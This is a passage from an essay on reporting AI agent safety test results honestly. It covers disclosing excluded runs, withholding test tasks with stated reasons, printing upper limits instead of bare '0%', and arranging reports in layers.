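The report should be just as open about discarded runs. If the team had started 55 runs and lost the logs of 15, "0 of 40 runs" would still be true. But if the event had occurred in every lost run, the rate would be 27 percent, and readers can't consider that possibility unless they know about the lost runs. The report should state how many runs the team excluded, why, and whether anyone decided to exclude a run after seeing its log. It should also list earlier batches on the same version, including practice runs that the team never meant to count.

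A company may have good reasons to keep its test tasks private, for example to stop them from ending up in a later model's training data. Navaie's code allows this if the company publicly states that it is withholding something, gives the reason, and sets a date or condition for reconsidering. Drug companies similarly keep their manufacturing methods secret while publishing trial protocols and side effects. A company that withholds its tasks should still report the counts, the window and the upper limit, because these would rarely help anyone cheat on a test.

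### Whether long caveats bury the finding

The two tables have 22 rows in total, and hardly any customers will read them all. Those who try may lose sight of the main result, which is that the team looked for a problem and didn't find one. Reporting an upper limit can also hurt sales, because "no events, upper limit 2.7 percent" can look like an admission that the agent misbehaves when a competitor reports "0%".

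Reuel and colleagues give some support to this objection. They argue that checklists heavily burden the people who fill them in and duplicate work across teams, and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. Their system therefore accepts partly completed records and shows researchers and policymakers different views of the same evidence.

The most important facts take up little space. "0 of 200" is about as short as "0.00%", and "within six hours" adds three words. The rest can go into layers, with one sentence for everyone, a paragraph for people deciding whether to use the agent, and full tables for anyone who wants to check the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor attests that it is fair. That attestation is worth copying, because a careful appendix doesn't help if the summary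 overstates the results. The harness can fill in many of the table rows automatically, including the versions, the length of each run and the reason it ended.

Even in a layered report, a company that prints an upper limit will look worse than one that prints only "0%", until customers, journals or regulators ask every company for the limit. Until then, a customer comparing two products can ask the company reporting "0%" how many decisions it tested and for how long, and calculate the limit from the answer.

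Some caveats should be cut. "Testing cannot guarantee safety" is true of every test, so readers learn nothing from it about this one. "We did not test runs longer than six hours" is worth keeping, because someone planning to leave the agent unattended over a weekend would have a reason to change their plans.
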